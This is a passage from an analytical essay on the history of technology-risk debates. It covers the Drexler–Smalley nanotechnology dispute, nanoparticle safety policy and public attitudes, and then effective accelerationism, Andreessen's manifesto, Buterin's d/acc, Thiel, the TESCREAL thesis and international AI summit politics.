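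Drexler replied that his factories would contain no enzymes. In a liquid, molecules collide at random, and chemists rely on some pairs being more reactive than others. In his factories, conveyors would carry the molecules and positioning devices would bring the right ones together. Keeping the wrong ones apart would prevent most unwanted reactions. He referred Smalley to his book *Nanosystems* (1992) for the calculations.

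Smalley was unconvinced, because many atoms have to move in a coordinated way when two molecules react, and a robot arm controls only a few of those movements. He agreed that pushing molecules together would produce a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. He had never seen a convincing argument that the list of reliable reactions was anything but "very, very short".

By this point Drexler and Smalley had arrived at a good question, which neither answered: how many useful reactions can a machine bring about solely by positioning molecules? Cells prove that molecular machines can build things, but not that machines working without water could build almost anything. Drexler also said that his analysis had "withstood a decade of scientific scrutiny", which counts for little without experiments. Smalley gave strong reasons to expect difficulty but did not prove that such machines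 were impossible. He was wrong to say that Drexler had implicitly admitted defeat by failing to supply a working strategy. In 2007 a British research council granted £2.5 million to a project to invent a machine that builds materials molecule by molecule, though by a different method from Drexler's.

Smalley ended by describing a recent talk he had given to about 700 school students near Houston, who had written essays beforehand. He read the best 30 and found that nearly half assumed self-copying robots were possible and that most were deeply worried about them. "You and people around you have scared our children", he told Drexler.

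Smalley's charge that Drexler had frightened children has no bearing on the chemistry. Children have nothing to fear from the machines if they are impossible, but some worry is reasonable if they can be built. Smalley could fairly ask people to be sure of a hazard before describing it to children, but he and Drexler were disputing whether this one was real. His evidence of harm was also odd, because it came from student essays titled "Why I Am a Nanogeek", and fear had evidently not put these students off nanotechnology.

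### The study that Congress dropped

Two days after the exchange appeared on 1 December 2003, President George W. Bush signed the first American law devoted to nanotechnology. The House of Representatives had wanted it to include a study of whether molecular manufacturing was technically feasible and, if so, how long it would take and what research it required. The final text of U.S. Congress' *21st Century Nanotechnology Research and Development Act* (2003) instead orders a study of "molecular self-assembly", a different process in which molecules arrange themselves without a machine to place them, as soap molecules do in the skin of a bubble. Nobody doubted that self-assembly was possible, and a trade newsletter compared the new study to investigating whether a sharp knife can sharpen a stick.

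Drexler's supporters blamed the NanoBusiness Alliance, which represented companies in the field. Its president, Mark Modzelewski, ridiculed them as "denizens of their mom's basements" who had imagined a conspiracy, according to The New Atlantis. But another Alliance officer, Nathan Tinker, had already described the lobbying to a reporter. In Semiconductor Digest's *Nano re-created in business’s image; is this the best of all futures?* (2004), he says the Alliance's leaders told Senator John McCain's staff that the study was a problem. The leaders wanted the government to concentrate on technologies that would have a market within about 15 years.

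Tinker asked what anyone would learn from a study that might cost $5 million, beyond a collection of Drexler's writings and some conference papers. The question was reasonable, since a committee couldn't have settled the chemistry by reading. But it could have identified which experiments would help, and $5 million was about 0.14% of the roughly $3.7 billion that the law authorised over four years. Foresight Institute's *NanoBusiness Alliance spokesman attacks MNT* reproduces Modzelewski's more scornful reason, that neither legitimate scientists nor Congress had any interest in "Drexler's futuristic sci-fi notions".

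Some members of Congress were evidently interested in self-replication. In the House debate, Michael Burgess of Texas looked forward to "an age of self-replication". The New Atlantis argued that politicians were paying for Drexler's revolution while the industry was selling products such as stain-resistant trousers. Sparrow (2007), in *Revolutionary and Familiar, Inevitable and Precarious*, finds the same contradiction throughout the promotion of nanotechnology: enthusiasts said both that it would transform the world and that it was nothing very new.

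The law still addressed the hazard. A separate clause required the National Research Council, which advises the government on science, to study whether the country needed standards or guidelines for "self-replicating nanoscale machines" and their release into nature. Congress was asking how to regulate these machines without first asking whether anyone could build them. In its review, published in 2006, the council considered Drexler's ideas after all. It concluded that nobody could yet reliably predict the range of reactions, speed or error rate of the manufacturing he proposed, and it recommended funding experiments.

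By then Drexler had lost his standing in the field. In 2006 the physicist Richard Jones called Drexler's name "the name that can't be spoken in polite society". Drexler and Chris Phoenix had published an article in 2004 explaining that molecular manufacturing would not need free-roaming machines that copy themselves, and that military misuse was a more pressing danger. Journalists reported this as a retreat from his warning about grey goo, and few people took up the warning about military misuse.

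### Toxic particles gain a hearing

Promoters were at first almost as dismissive of the other hazard, that nanomaterials might be poisonous. In July 2003 Greenpeace UK published a fairly balanced report on nanotechnology that did not call for a moratorium, though it said one might become necessary if industry failed to pay for more safety research. Modzelewski called the report "industrial terrorism". Smalley, in remarks quoted by the New Statesman, answered worries about toxicity by saying, "After all, we’re not advising that you eat nanotech stuff".

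Some promoters argued that small particles are nothing new. Laurent and Petit point out that a litre of city air typically contains 10 to 20 million of them, that much of industry produces them, and that a strict moratorium would cover many existing products. This is a good objection to a broad ban, but it doesn't show that the particles are harmless. Asbestos was a familiar product too, and a substance can behave differently as a nanoparticle, which is why companies want to use it in that form.

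Toxicologists soon found that carbon nanotubes, which are extremely thin and durable tubes of carbon, caused clumps of inflamed tissue in the lungs of rats and mice. In May 2004 a report by the insurer Swiss Re compared the risks of nanotubes with those of asbestos, which had cost insurers a fortune. Rip and van Amerom regard this report as the point of no return. Another insurer, Munich Re, had raised similar concerns in 2002 but attracted almost no attention. Sherwood Boehlert, the chairman of the House science committee, had responded to the Greenpeace report by saying that there would always be "people on the extreme". In 2005 he called for more safety research, saying "this is the time to act, before we cause problems".

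In Britain, the government had asked the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering to investigate, partly because of the controversy over Prince Charles. In their July 2004 report, the academies took the risks of nanoparticles seriously but considered grey goo not worth researching. They advised laboratories and factories to treat manufactured nanoparticles as hazardous and keep them out of the environment as far as possible until scientists knew more. They also advised regulators to treat a chemical in nanoparticle form as a new substance. This was the weaker form of precaution, since it restricted exposure without stopping research.

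American funding was less impressive. The 2003 law authorised about $24.8 million for the Environmental Protection Agency over four years, or 0.7% of the total. Other agencies could also fund safety research, but the law set aside no sum for it. The government later said it had spent $68 million on such research in 2006. Mody (2008), in *The larger world of nano*, reports an outside inventory that found this figure was $55 million too high but omitted another $8 million of relevant spending, so the true figure was about $21 million. By 2009, planned spending was $76.4 million.

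Regulators also needed to know which companies were making which nanomaterials. Britain began a voluntary reporting scheme in 2006 and received only about a dozen submissions in two years. The US Environmental Protection Agency began its own voluntary scheme in 2008. About 30 companies took part, and the agency estimated that roughly 90% of the nanoscale materials likely to be on the market had gone unreported. France made reporting compulsory in 2013 for anyone who produces, imports or distributes more than 100 grams a year, and companies declared about 500,000 tonnes in the first year. The United States introduced a compulsory one-time report in 2017. Companies had little reason to volunteer, because disclosure took effort and might help competitors. Fear of the public probably made them more reluctant, since some firms had already begun to remove the word "nano" from their labels.

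### Framing, chemistry or funding?

A toxicologist could put nanotubes into a rat's lungs and look at the result, but nobody had an assembler to test. This difference helps explain why particles came to be taken seriously as a hazard while assemblers no longer were. It explains more than contempt for frightened people does, because promoters showed contempt for both fears. It was also a good reason to write rules for particles first.

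But it was a poor reason to cancel the feasibility study, since people commission such studies when they don't know the answer. Smalley's letters can't have caused the cancellation either, because Congress had settled the text before they appeared, though his 2001 article may have encouraged it. Concern for funding explains the cancellation better. Tinker explained the lobbying in terms of return on investment, and the companies he represented sold materials, not assemblers. Drexler similarly concluded that the field no longer needed a prophet once it had secured its money. Financial interest also helped the particle hazard get attention, because insurers feared another asbestos and manufacturers wanted to know what rules to expect.

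The talk of science fiction and frightened children probably affected reputations more than the law. It made Drexler an embarrassing ally and let officials ignore the question of assemblers for years without having to show that Smalley was right.

### Nanophobia-phobia

In *Folk Theories of Nanotechnologists* (2006), Arie Rip examined the beliefs behind experts' fear of public fear. He used "folk theory" to mean a generalisation that people draw from some experience and use to guide action without checking it systematically. One such theory was that experts had to deal with a public ready to panic. Rip called the experts' exaggerated fear of this panic "nanophobia-phobia".

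Much of the fear of a public backlash rested on an analogy with genetically modified crops. Vicki Colvin, who directed a nanotechnology centre at Rice University, told Congress in 2003 that public feeling about the crops had gone from "wow" to "yuck", and that nanotechnology could go the same way. According to *Nanophobia-phobia?*, Rip objected that genetic engineering had critics from the beginning, as the disputes in Cambridge in the 1970s confirm. Although Colvin's history was doubtful, she sensibly concluded from it that scientists should study the risks early. *Narratives for Nanotech* (Toumey, 2005) compares such stories to myths, which people tell about the past to justify something in the present.

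Kearnes, Macnaghten and Wilsdon interviewed ten leading participants in the dispute over genetically modified crops for *Governing at the Nanoscale* (2006). They found that British regulators had assessed the direct risks of each crop separately and treated wider social questions as marginal. People who objected to the power of large companies therefore had to argue about safety. Mody likewise traces the opposition largely to distrust of corporations and officials, especially after mad cow disease. If these accounts are right, scientists who tried to prevent a similar dispute over nanotechnology by assuring people that particles were safe were not addressing the main objection.

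The evidence fairly consistently suggests that the public was not panicking. In a survey by Michael Cobb and Jane Macoubrie, Americans who knew the novel *Prey* viewed nanotechnology more favourably than those who didn't, though they were somewhat less inclined to trust business leaders to control the risks. The novel may not have caused the favourable view, since people who like technology are more likely to pick up a thriller about it, but it hadn't turned its readers against the field. Alpert, in *Public Engagement with Nanoscale Science and Engineering*, cites interviews at a Chicago science museum, where most visitors who knew of nanotechnology were untroubled and some mentioned science fiction only as a joke. In 2006 a German bathroom cleaner called Magic Nano made its users ill, and many commentators expected a crisis of confidence, but none came. The product may not even have contained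 a nanomaterial.

Mody also reports a 2007 survey of 1,015 American adults and 363 leading nanoscientists. It asked both groups which harms they expected from nanotechnology.

| Possible harm | Public | Scientists |
|---|---|---|
| New health problems from nanoparticles | 20% | 30% |
| Loss of privacy | 44% | 30% |
| An arms race | 33% | 15% |
| Loss of American jobs | 38% | 6% |

The scientists were more worried than the public about toxic particles, the one hazard policymakers were discussing at length, but less worried about everything else on the list. Yet the American programme planned to spend nearly twice as much in 2009 on health and environmental safety as on education, outreach and research into social effects combined. The safety research was worthwhile, but it could not reassure people who expected to lose their jobs.

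Many scientists had no better information than the people they thought irrational. When the researcher Maria Powell interviewed nanoscientists in about 2005, nearly all relied on outlets such as CNN and The New York Times for news of toxicity, and only one had read a scientific paper on it. Several blamed concern about toxicity on activists and "ill-informed Luddites". This attitude may have affected workplace safety. In a survey of 82 laboratories and manufacturers, 43% saw no special risk in their nanomaterials, and organisations that did see one were more likely to monitor the air and handle waste separately.

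Longer discussions produced more unease than the surveys did. *Researching technoscientific concerns in-the-making* (Macnaghten, 2010) describes five groups in London and Manchester that each met twice for two hours in 2005. Most participants began with almost no knowledge and became enthusiastic, especially about medicine, but then came to doubt that anyone would control the technology for the common good. One woman initially liked the sound of a nanotechnology face cream. A week later, after hearing how little anyone knew about the particles, she said she wouldn't touch it "with a barge pole". Another participant assumed that companies would sell it anyway because there was "too much money in it".

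These groups weren't a random sample, and the organisers had shown them warnings as well as promises, so the study can't be used to estimate how many Britons would have reacted this way. It is still evidence against the belief that people distrust a technology only because they know too little about it. In an experiment by the legal scholar Dan Kahan and his colleagues, information also moved people in different directions depending on their values. But the groups' reasoning was hardly hysterical, since they wanted to know who had tested the products and who would profit from them, and the Royal Society had itself just recommended more testing.

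In November 2005 Kearnes and colleagues brought 12 of the participants together with 12 nanoscientists at the Natural History Museum in London. The conversation was friendly, and the two groups agreed on a good deal. One scientist noticed that the others kept returning to questions of responsibility and control, and said, "It's the same things I worry about when I'm not being a scientist."

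## What does effective accelerationism say about caution, and where did it come from?

Promoters of nanotechnology worried that the public would be afraid, but the founders of effective accelerationism, or e/acc, thought the fearful people were their own colleagues in the technology industry. They argued that physics favours growth, so caution about AI obstructs a process people ought to help along. Their documented sources are some ideas from thermodynamics, the British philosopher Nick Land and a dislike of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has put much of its effort into AI safety. Some critics trace accelerationism back to the Russian Cosmists, but there is little evidence for that link beyond resemblance.

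The movement started partly as a joke. Know Your Meme dates the earliest posts to 31 May and 1 June 2022, when one participant announced that he had "invented a new philosophy with the boys". Beff Jezos, one of the founders, admits that his announcement was a bit of a "shitpost", according to The New Atlantis' *Tech Strikes Back*. He was more earnest about what the movement opposed, recalling in a conversation transcribed in diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023) that the founders had bonded while "ripping on EAs and AI safety".

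In December 2023 Forbes revealed that Beff Jezos was Guillaume Verdon, a physicist. Lonsdale says in *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement* that Verdon had led work on quantum deep learning at Google X before founding a computing company.

### The argument from thermodynamics

Verdon and his co-founder bayeslord set out their reasoning in July 2022, in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*. It runs roughly as follows:

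1. Matter with energy flowing through it tends to rearrange itself so as to capture more energy. The physicist Jeremy England calls this dissipative adaptation. Verdon and bayeslord infer that the universe "exponentially favors" futures in which matter captures more free energy (energy that can do work) and turns it into entropy, or disorder.
2. Living things copy themselves because more copies use up more energy, so evolution is a special case of the same principle.
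3. Intelligence helps living things find resources, and consciousness appears once intelligence is large and complex enough.
4. Companies and states are organisms on a larger scale. Capitalism makes them compete and directs resources to the useful ones, so it is itself a form of intelligence.
5. A system adapts faster when its parts vary more. Regulators work from crude models and suppress variety, so they slow adaptation.
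6. People should therefore let the market find uses for a new technology, which would be "much better than fear-mongering".

The trouble begins with the physics. *The predictive power of dissipative adaptation* places the first step at the core of the whole movement, and Verdon and bayeslord derive it from a real theorem, which compares the probability of a change with the probability of the same change running backwards:

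P(forward) / P(backward) = e^(ΔS/k)

Here ΔS is the entropy that the change produces and k is Boltzmann's constant. If a change produces entropy of 10k, it is e^10, or about 22,000, times more likely than its reversal. This is why a broken egg doesn't reassemble itself. But the theorem can't be used to predict whether the egg will fall, or which of two possible futures is more likely. A future that produces less entropy may be more likely because matter can reach it more easily. A process can also produce entropy very quickly without being a step towards intelligence, as a forest fire does.

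The fifth step relies on the biologist Ronald Fisher's theorem that a population's average fitness rises at a rate equal to its variance in fitness. Fitness here means success in leaving descendants, so the theorem applies to the spread of a virus as much as to the spread of anything people want. It also assumes that some of the population survives. If one variant in a million could kill everybody, a population that produces more variants is more likely to produce that one. Accelerationists need to show that AI contains no such variant, which they can't do with Fisher's theorem.

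A change of wording in the *Notes* matters more than either of these problems. Early on, growing systems convert free energy into "entropy", but when Verdon and bayeslord later discuss the "will of the universe", those systems convert it into "utility". Nothing in between explains why a universe that favours entropy, which fires are good at producing, should also favour utility, which hospitals are good at producing.

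### Replies to the obvious objection

Critics object that what nature tends towards need not be good. E/acc writers often reply that nobody can stop the acceleration, so people might as well embrace it. Even if that prediction is right, it doesn't show that the outcome would be good.

Verdon and bayeslord have a better reply. They write that trying to hold civilisation in a "static equilibrium" is "a recipe for catastrophic failure", because societies that adapt will outlast those that don't. On this view, people need growth to keep whatever else they value. The argument has considerable merit, but it supports only as much growth as survival requires, and people who want to slow AI because it might kill everyone are also arguing for survival.

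A commenter below *Based Beff Jezos and the Accelerationists* defends Verdon on different grounds. The commenter writes that Verdon doesn't want murderous machines, because he thinks a world with less consciousness would be worth less, and that he trusts markets to prevent that outcome. This defence no longer derives values from physics, since the worth of consciousness is a separate moral premise. The defence also depends on whether competition favours conscious machines over unconscious ones. Verdon and bayeslord assert that "zombie" intelligences would be at an evolutionary disadvantage, but they offer no evidence, and bacteria have competed successfully for more than three billion years, presumably without an inner life.

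Part of the dispute is about values. The founders declare "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", meaning that minds could carry on in machines, and Verdon calls himself a post-humanist. Someone who would tolerate the end of humanity if conscious machines replaced it will accept risks that most people would not, and calling those people scared doesn't address this difference in values. Still, according to The New Atlantis, both founders have repeatedly supported work on aligning AI with human welfare, and bayeslord called it valuable "reliability engineering", adding that he also wanted "the apocalyptoids and the power hungry to lose".

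### Andreessen's list of enemies

The most widely read accelerationist text is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, by the investor Marc Andreessen (2023). He lists @BasedBeffJezos and @bayeslord first among his "patron saints" and endorses accelerationism, which he defines as deliberately propelling technological development. He says almost nothing about thermodynamics. He bases his case on markets, which he calls a "discovery machine", and on the claim that only technology can keep an economy growing for ever.

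Under the heading "The Enemy", Andreessen describes a six-decade "mass demoralization campaign" conducted under names that include "existential risk", "sustainability", "tech ethics", "trust and safety" and "risk management". He insists that his enemies are bad ideas and not bad people, but a little later he describes the people as "captured" by these ideas and suffering from *ressentiment*, which he calls a "witches' brew of resentment, bitterness, and rage". Like Max More in his reply to Bill Joy, he quotes Nietzsche's Zarathustra, but he uses a different passage, about the "Last Man", who wants only comfort.

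Marc Andreessen reserves his harshest criticism for the precautionary principle, which he calls "deeply immoral". He claims that it would have prevented nearly all progress since the discovery of fire, and that its inventors meant it to stop civilian nuclear power. The claim about fire has some force against the strictest versions of the principle, but not against the one governments adopted in the 1992 Rio Declaration. The claim about nuclear power is historically wrong, because German officials developed the principle in the early 1970s, largely in connection with air pollution.

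Andreessen lists deaths that AI might prevent, in car crashes, in pandemics and from friendly fire in war, and then states that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". AI could prevent such deaths, but the word "any" makes the claim too strong. A government could delay the training of the largest general-purpose models without delaying software that reads scans, and such a delay might cause few deaths or none. His description of preventable deaths as "a form of murder" is also too broad. It would make an investor who backs a photo-sharing app instead of a malaria vaccine a murderer, and Andreessen presumably doesn't believe that.

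All five of the moves that recur in growth-versus-fear framing appear in his manifesto, and most of them appear in the *Notes*.

| Move | *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* | Andreessen |
|---|---|---|
| Calling critics fearful | "AGI alarmists" | Critics' "fears are unwarranted" |
| Counting delay as a loss | Stasis would forgo "huge potential benefits" | Deceleration "will cost lives" |
| Listing failed warnings | No list, though the founders predict that attachment to the human form will one day look like geocentrism | Growth continued despite "howling from Communists and Luddites" |
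| Pointing to a rival | Adaptive systems will outperform static ones | Weak democracies "lose to their autocratic rivals" |
| Appealing to nature or destiny | The "will of the universe" | An upward spiral of markets and invention that "never ends" |

### "Doomer" and "decel"

Neither of these labels appears in Andreessen's manifesto, but accelerationists use them constantly online. "Decel", short for decelerationist, rhymes with "incel", an insult for lonely and resentful men. The New Atlantis reports that e/acc's founders find their cautious colleagues timid and docile.

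Labels such as "doomer" and "decel" turn a claim about a hazard into a type of person, whom others can mock without examining the claim. They also hide differences of degree. A researcher who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% is called a doomer along with one who puts it at 95%, and a supporter of a six-month pause is called a decel along with someone who wants a permanent ban. Finally, the labels leave speed as the only thing to disagree about. Techdirt's *Effective Accelerationism Is Just Technological Authoritarianism With A Smile* objects to this last effect, the choice between "accelerate or die", though its own title is also polemical.

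"Doomer" is also inaccurate for most of the people it describes. It suggests someone who has given up, but a person campaigning for a treaty believes people can still avoid the catastrophe.

Accelerationists sometimes argue against caution instead of just labeling it. When the founders debated AI safety on the podcast Moment of Zen, one chapter was titled "Doomerism has an unpriced opportunity cost of upside". It is fair to complain that people who urge caution don't count the benefits it could forgo.

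The movement's swagger may have backfired. The musician Grimes, who moves in the same circles, told its founders in 2023 that they were "freaking people out" and causing alarmed non-profits to campaign for regulation.

### Buterin's defensive acceleration

Vitalik Buterin, who created the Ethereum blockchain, took neither side. In *My techno-optimism*, published in November 2023, he argued that delaying technology usually does great harm, but that AI is different enough from other inventions to deserve unusual care. He called his proposal d/acc, keeping the accelerationists' suffix. The "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised or differential. He wants to speed up the technologies that make it easier to protect people than to attack them, rather than set one pace for all technology. His examples include better air filtering, early detection of new diseases, software that people can prove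 secure, and tools that help readers judge disputed claims.

According to Unchained, Buterin complained that both accelerationists and safety advocates had too many plans for "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power". That group would be the companies that win the race if accelerationists got their way, or whoever can slow or stop development if safety advocates did.

Buterin did not rule out slowing AI down, however. In January 2025 he suggested making users, deployers and developers of AI legally liable for harm and, if that proved too weak, preparing a worldwide "soft pause". According to ChainCatcher's *Vitalik published a long article titled "d/acc* (2025), the pause could cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99%. Industrial AI chips would need regular authorisation from several international bodies to keep running. These bodies could only approve all the chips or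 none, so nobody could use the system to cripple a single rival. Buterin calls himself a techno-optimist but has designed a moratorium, so neither "decel" nor "accelerationist" is a useful label for him.

His position has weaknesses. It may be easier to train a machine to manipulate people than to train one to protect them from manipulation, in which case AI would help attackers more than defenders. His confidence also rests partly on problems such as smog and the ozone hole, which people noticed and then fixed over many years. They might not get a second attempt with a sufficiently powerful AI, which is presumably why he wanted to keep the option of a pause. Still, the idea had some practical appeal to both camps. Entrepreneur First, a start-up incubator, opened a programme for defensive technologies and advertised it on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation with roots in effective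 altruism.

### Thiel on fear and tyranny

Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal and the data-analysis company Palantir, voiced a stranger version of Buterin's worry about concentrated power in four private talks in San Francisco in September and October 2025. The talks were about the Antichrist, the deceiver whom many Christians expect to rule before the end of the world. They were off the record, but The Washington Post and The Guardian obtained recordings.

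Thiel argued that people terrified of nuclear war, engineered diseases or AI will accept a world government that promises "peace and safety", a phrase from St Paul, and that this government will be a tyranny. He had told The New York Times in June that the Antichrist would take over by constantly talking about Armageddon and existential risk. In the lectures he said that the Antichrist of this century would be "a Luddite who wants to stop all science", and gave the climate campaigner Greta Thunberg and Eliezer Yudkowsky as examples.

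Comparing a living person with the Antichrist is about as extreme as an attack on character can be. But Thiel also has a serious argument. He accepts that the hazards are real and says that the remedy might be worse, which in Hirschman's scheme is a claim of jeopardy. Yudkowsky does want a treaty that its members would enforce by bombing, and Nick Bostrom discussed worldwide surveillance as a possible defence against technologies that would let a few people destroy civilisation. A cost-benefit estimate is incomplete if it leaves out the risk of permanent dictatorship.

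But caution is much less likely to lead to tyranny than Thiel suggests. Governments have banned biological weapons and atmospheric nuclear tests without creating a world state. People can also surrender their freedom out of fear of falling behind, for instance if a government demands emergency powers to beat China in AI. When Ross Douthat of The New York Times asked him in an interview whether an Antichrist might find Palantir's tools useful, Thiel answered that he didn't think that was what he was doing. His own case depends on fear of a catastrophe, so he can't consistently dismiss other people for having such fears.

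### Two studies of the rhetoric

Quotations from a few loud men may misrepresent how AI's leaders usually write. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) tried to measure how these leaders write about AI. He listed 19 executives and investors with power over AI, collected their essays, opinion pieces and book chapters since 2017, and chose two texts by each of the seven who had engaged most with the subject. He then labelled individual sentences. Some labels marked excessive faith in technology, such as the promise of a utopian future. Others marked responses to concerns, including "dismissal", which means rejecting a concern as ignorance or fear-mongering without refuting it. Dismissal closely resembles the first move in the table.

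Each code had a weight of 1 or 2, and Pérez-Urbina adjusted the totals for length. He defined a text's "adherence" as its score for the doctrine minus its score against it, and its "balance" as the smaller score divided by the sum of both, so that 0.5 is perfectly even. A text scoring 10 for and 5 against would have an adherence of 5 and a balance of 0.33.

The executives differed widely. Both of Andreessen's texts were extremely one-sided in favour, while a 2023 speech by Dario Amodei of Anthropic was strongly against. In 13 of the 14 texts, the writer acknowledged risks and then managed or justified them in ways that favoured technology. Andreessen's manifesto was the exception. Pérez-Urbina found that it acknowledged no concerns, and it was also the largest source of dismissals. Five of the seven authors became more favourable over time, and the most extreme scores in both directions came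 after the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022.

The finding about the manifesto is slightly too strong, because Andreessen does mention the complaint that machines take choices away from people. He calls it "undoubtedly true" before saying that abundance more than makes up for it. A larger problem is that the scoring counts refuting a concern as support for the doctrine, whether or not the refutation is correct. Proposing a technical fix counts double, so an engineer who recommended seat belts would score as a believer. Pérez-Urbina offers the numbers only as a guide to closer reading and acknowledges that two texts per person can't show that anyone's convictions changed. The scores do show that Andreessen was an outlier in 2023, even among people who stood to profit from AI.

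Oldenburg and Papyshev's *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) is a smaller comparison that relies less on numbers. It covers one text from each of three camps, namely Andreessen's manifesto, a statement of the dangers of AI by Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the research philosophy of the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), which concentrates on present harms such as surveillance and exploitation. The paper examines each text's vision of the future, its values, its view of science and how much control it leaves to people.

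Oldenburg and Papyshev found that Andreessen makes caution illegitimate by treating worries about inequality, ethics or safety as irrational or ideological. More surprisingly, they claim that all three camps are determinists, who regard the future as fixed unless people adopt the camp's own remedy. This fits Andreessen fairly well, since he presents the market's upward spiral as nearly automatic, but it fits MIRI badly. MIRI's warning is like a doctor telling a patient to stop smoking or die, which isn't fatalistic because it only makes sense if the patient can stop. Their claim that each camp narrows the choice to its own solution is more convincing. They don't claim to know how such ideas reach policymakers.

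### The TESCREAL thesis

In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), DAIR's founder, the computer scientist Timnit Gebru, and the philosopher Émile Torres offer a theory of where accelerationists and their opponents both came from. The acronym stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism (the expectation that machines will soon surpass human intelligence and transform everything), cosmism, rationalism (the online community that grew up around Yudkowsky's writing), effective altruism and longtermism (which gives great moral weight to the far future). Gebru and Torres argue that these movements descend from twentieth-century eugenics, that they share members, funders and a dream of utopia through artificial general intelligence, and that they have driven the race to build such intelligence.

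E/acc has no letter in the acronym TESCREAL, but Torres considers it closely related to the ideologies that do. In Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia*, Torres asks readers to imagine a map of ideologies five feet across, on which accelerationism and effective altruism lie "about an inch apart" and the field of AI ethics is some three feet away. Torres therefore places Verdon's views in the same family as those of the people Verdon calls doomers.

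Much of the evidence about people and money is solid. Bostrom and Yudkowsky took part in the extropians' discussions. Yudkowsky later helped found the rationalist community, and Bostrom's institute at Oxford became a centre of longtermism. Thiel gave more than a million dollars to Yudkowsky's institute, years before naming Yudkowsky in a lecture on the Antichrist. The founders of DeepMind, now Google's main AI laboratory, approached Thiel for money at a conference that Yudkowsky's institute had helped organise, and he became one of their first investors.

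The link with eugenics is harder to judge. Julian Huxley, the biologist who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, was also president of the British Eugenics Society. But people can adopt the word without adopting eugenics, and the extropians loathed state coercion, which the old eugenicists relied on. Gebru and Torres reply that a newer eugenics works through individual choices about enhancement. Whether that should be called eugenics depends on whether eugenics was wrong because it coerced people or because it ranked them, and reasonable people disagree.

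In 2023, the sociologist and left-wing transhumanist James Hughes and his co-author Eli Sennesh said an early version of the thesis resembled a conspiracy theory, because it treated overlapping friendships as a single project and ignored the many socialists who had hoped for radical technology. Ozy Brennan, a writer sympathetic to effective altruism, argued in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle* (2024) that the label hides deep disagreements among the people it covers. Torres concedes important differences but thinks the shared vision of the future matters more.

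Which of them is right depends on how the label is used. The thesis holds up reasonably well as a history of who met whom from the extropians onward, but it fails as a guide to policy because belonging to the bundle doesn't predict whether a person will want to speed AI up or shut it down. Citation Needed's *Effective obfuscation* makes the more modest claim that effective altruism and e/acc both give a "thin philosophical veneer" to Silicon Valley's old impulses. That may be true of some investors, but it is hard to apply to someone who wants the industry to stop building its most valuable product.

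### Borrowed ideas and family likeness

Land is the predecessor whom accelerationists openly acknowledge. In a note to their founding text, Verdon and bayeslord credit him with the view that capitalism is a form of intelligence, and Andreessen takes the phrase "techno-capital machine" from him. But Andreessen reverses its meaning. Land wrote in a 1994 essay that "Nothing human makes it out of the near-future", whereas Andreessen says the machine may be "the most pro-human thing there is". Verdon's indifference to biology is closer to Land's view.

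Some of Land's earlier readers rejected the new movement. Xenogothic's *Effective Accelerationism* (2023), by one of the earlier accelerationists, describes e/acc as a "centrist accelerationism". The blogger found it very funny that Garry Tan, the head of the start-up incubator Y Combinator, had protested that "Technological optimism is at the core of e/acc" and that he was a moderate Democrat.

Andreessen names other influences in his list of patron saints. They include Virginia Postrel, who divided the world into dynamists and stasists; Ray Kurzweil, known for predicting the singularity; and Filippo Tommaso Marinetti, the Italian Futurist who later helped write the first Fascist manifesto. Andreessen paraphrases Marinetti's demand that poetry be a violent assault on unknown forces, replacing "poetry" with "technology".

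The extropian connection is looser. Verdon said in the 2023 conversation that he once had a "cosmic posthumanist/transhumanist bent", and the name of his company, Extropic, echoes More's "extropy". Yet More, who wrote the proactionary principle, is missing from Andreessen's list, and the founding notes contrast e/acc with transhumanism. Giulio Prisco, an extropian since the 1990s who also calls himself a cosmist, saw a likeness. In Turing Church's *Effective accelerationism (e/acc) is good* (2023), he writes that e/acc gives him "similar vibes" and guesses that it is a new instance of a common spirit. His account is good evidence of the likeness, but he came to e/acc as a reader and can't say where its founders got their ideas.

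There is even less evidence that the Russian Cosmists influenced effective accelerationism. The C in TESCREAL refers mainly to a modern version of Cosmism that the AI researcher Ben Goertzel set out in *A Cosmist Manifesto* (2010), taking the name from the Russians. A 2014 anthology of accelerationist writing reprinted a piece by Nikolai Fedorov, so some earlier accelerationists had read him. But Verdon, bayeslord and Andreessen cite neither him nor Konstantin Tsiolkovsky, even where they use Tsiolkovsky's phrase about the will of the universe. Fedorov's views also fit poorly with a movement that trusts competition, since he thought that rivalry between merchants led to war.

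## Did the framing change government policy on AI?

The growth-versus-fear framing probably did little to change American policy on AI between 2023 and 2025. In 2023 the government was asking AI companies for the results of their safety tests, and by February 2025 the vice president was complaining about hand-wringing over safety, but a change of president explains most of that shift. The framing more plausibly helped keep a safety bill from a vote in the Senate in September 2026. Several decisions went against the framing, including a Senate vote of 99 to 1 to let states continue regulating AI.

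### From Bletchley to Paris

In November 2023 Britain held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. The United States, China, 26 other countries and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". In February 2025 France hosted a later summit in Paris and called it the AI Action Summit. US Vice President JD Vance began his speech there by saying he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety, and that such conferences were often "too self-conscious, too risk-averse". The United States then declined to sign the closing statement, which about 60 countries, including China, signed.

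Here Vice President Vance used the framing explicitly on the same day as the decision. But the summits were already moving away from safety when he arrived. The French had chosen the summit's name and widened its agenda in 2024, before Trump won the election. President Macron wanted investment and used the event to announce €109 billion of it.

The refusal to sign is also hard to attribute to the framing, because the statement was mostly about making AI inclusive and sustainable and contained few safety commitments. Britain didn't sign either, but for almost the opposite reason to Vance's, complaining that the text did too little about national security. Trump had ordered withdrawals from the Paris climate agreement and the World Health Organization on his first day back in office. A government with that attitude to international agreements would probably have refused to sign this one even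 if nobody had called caution timid.

### Biden's order and the two institutes

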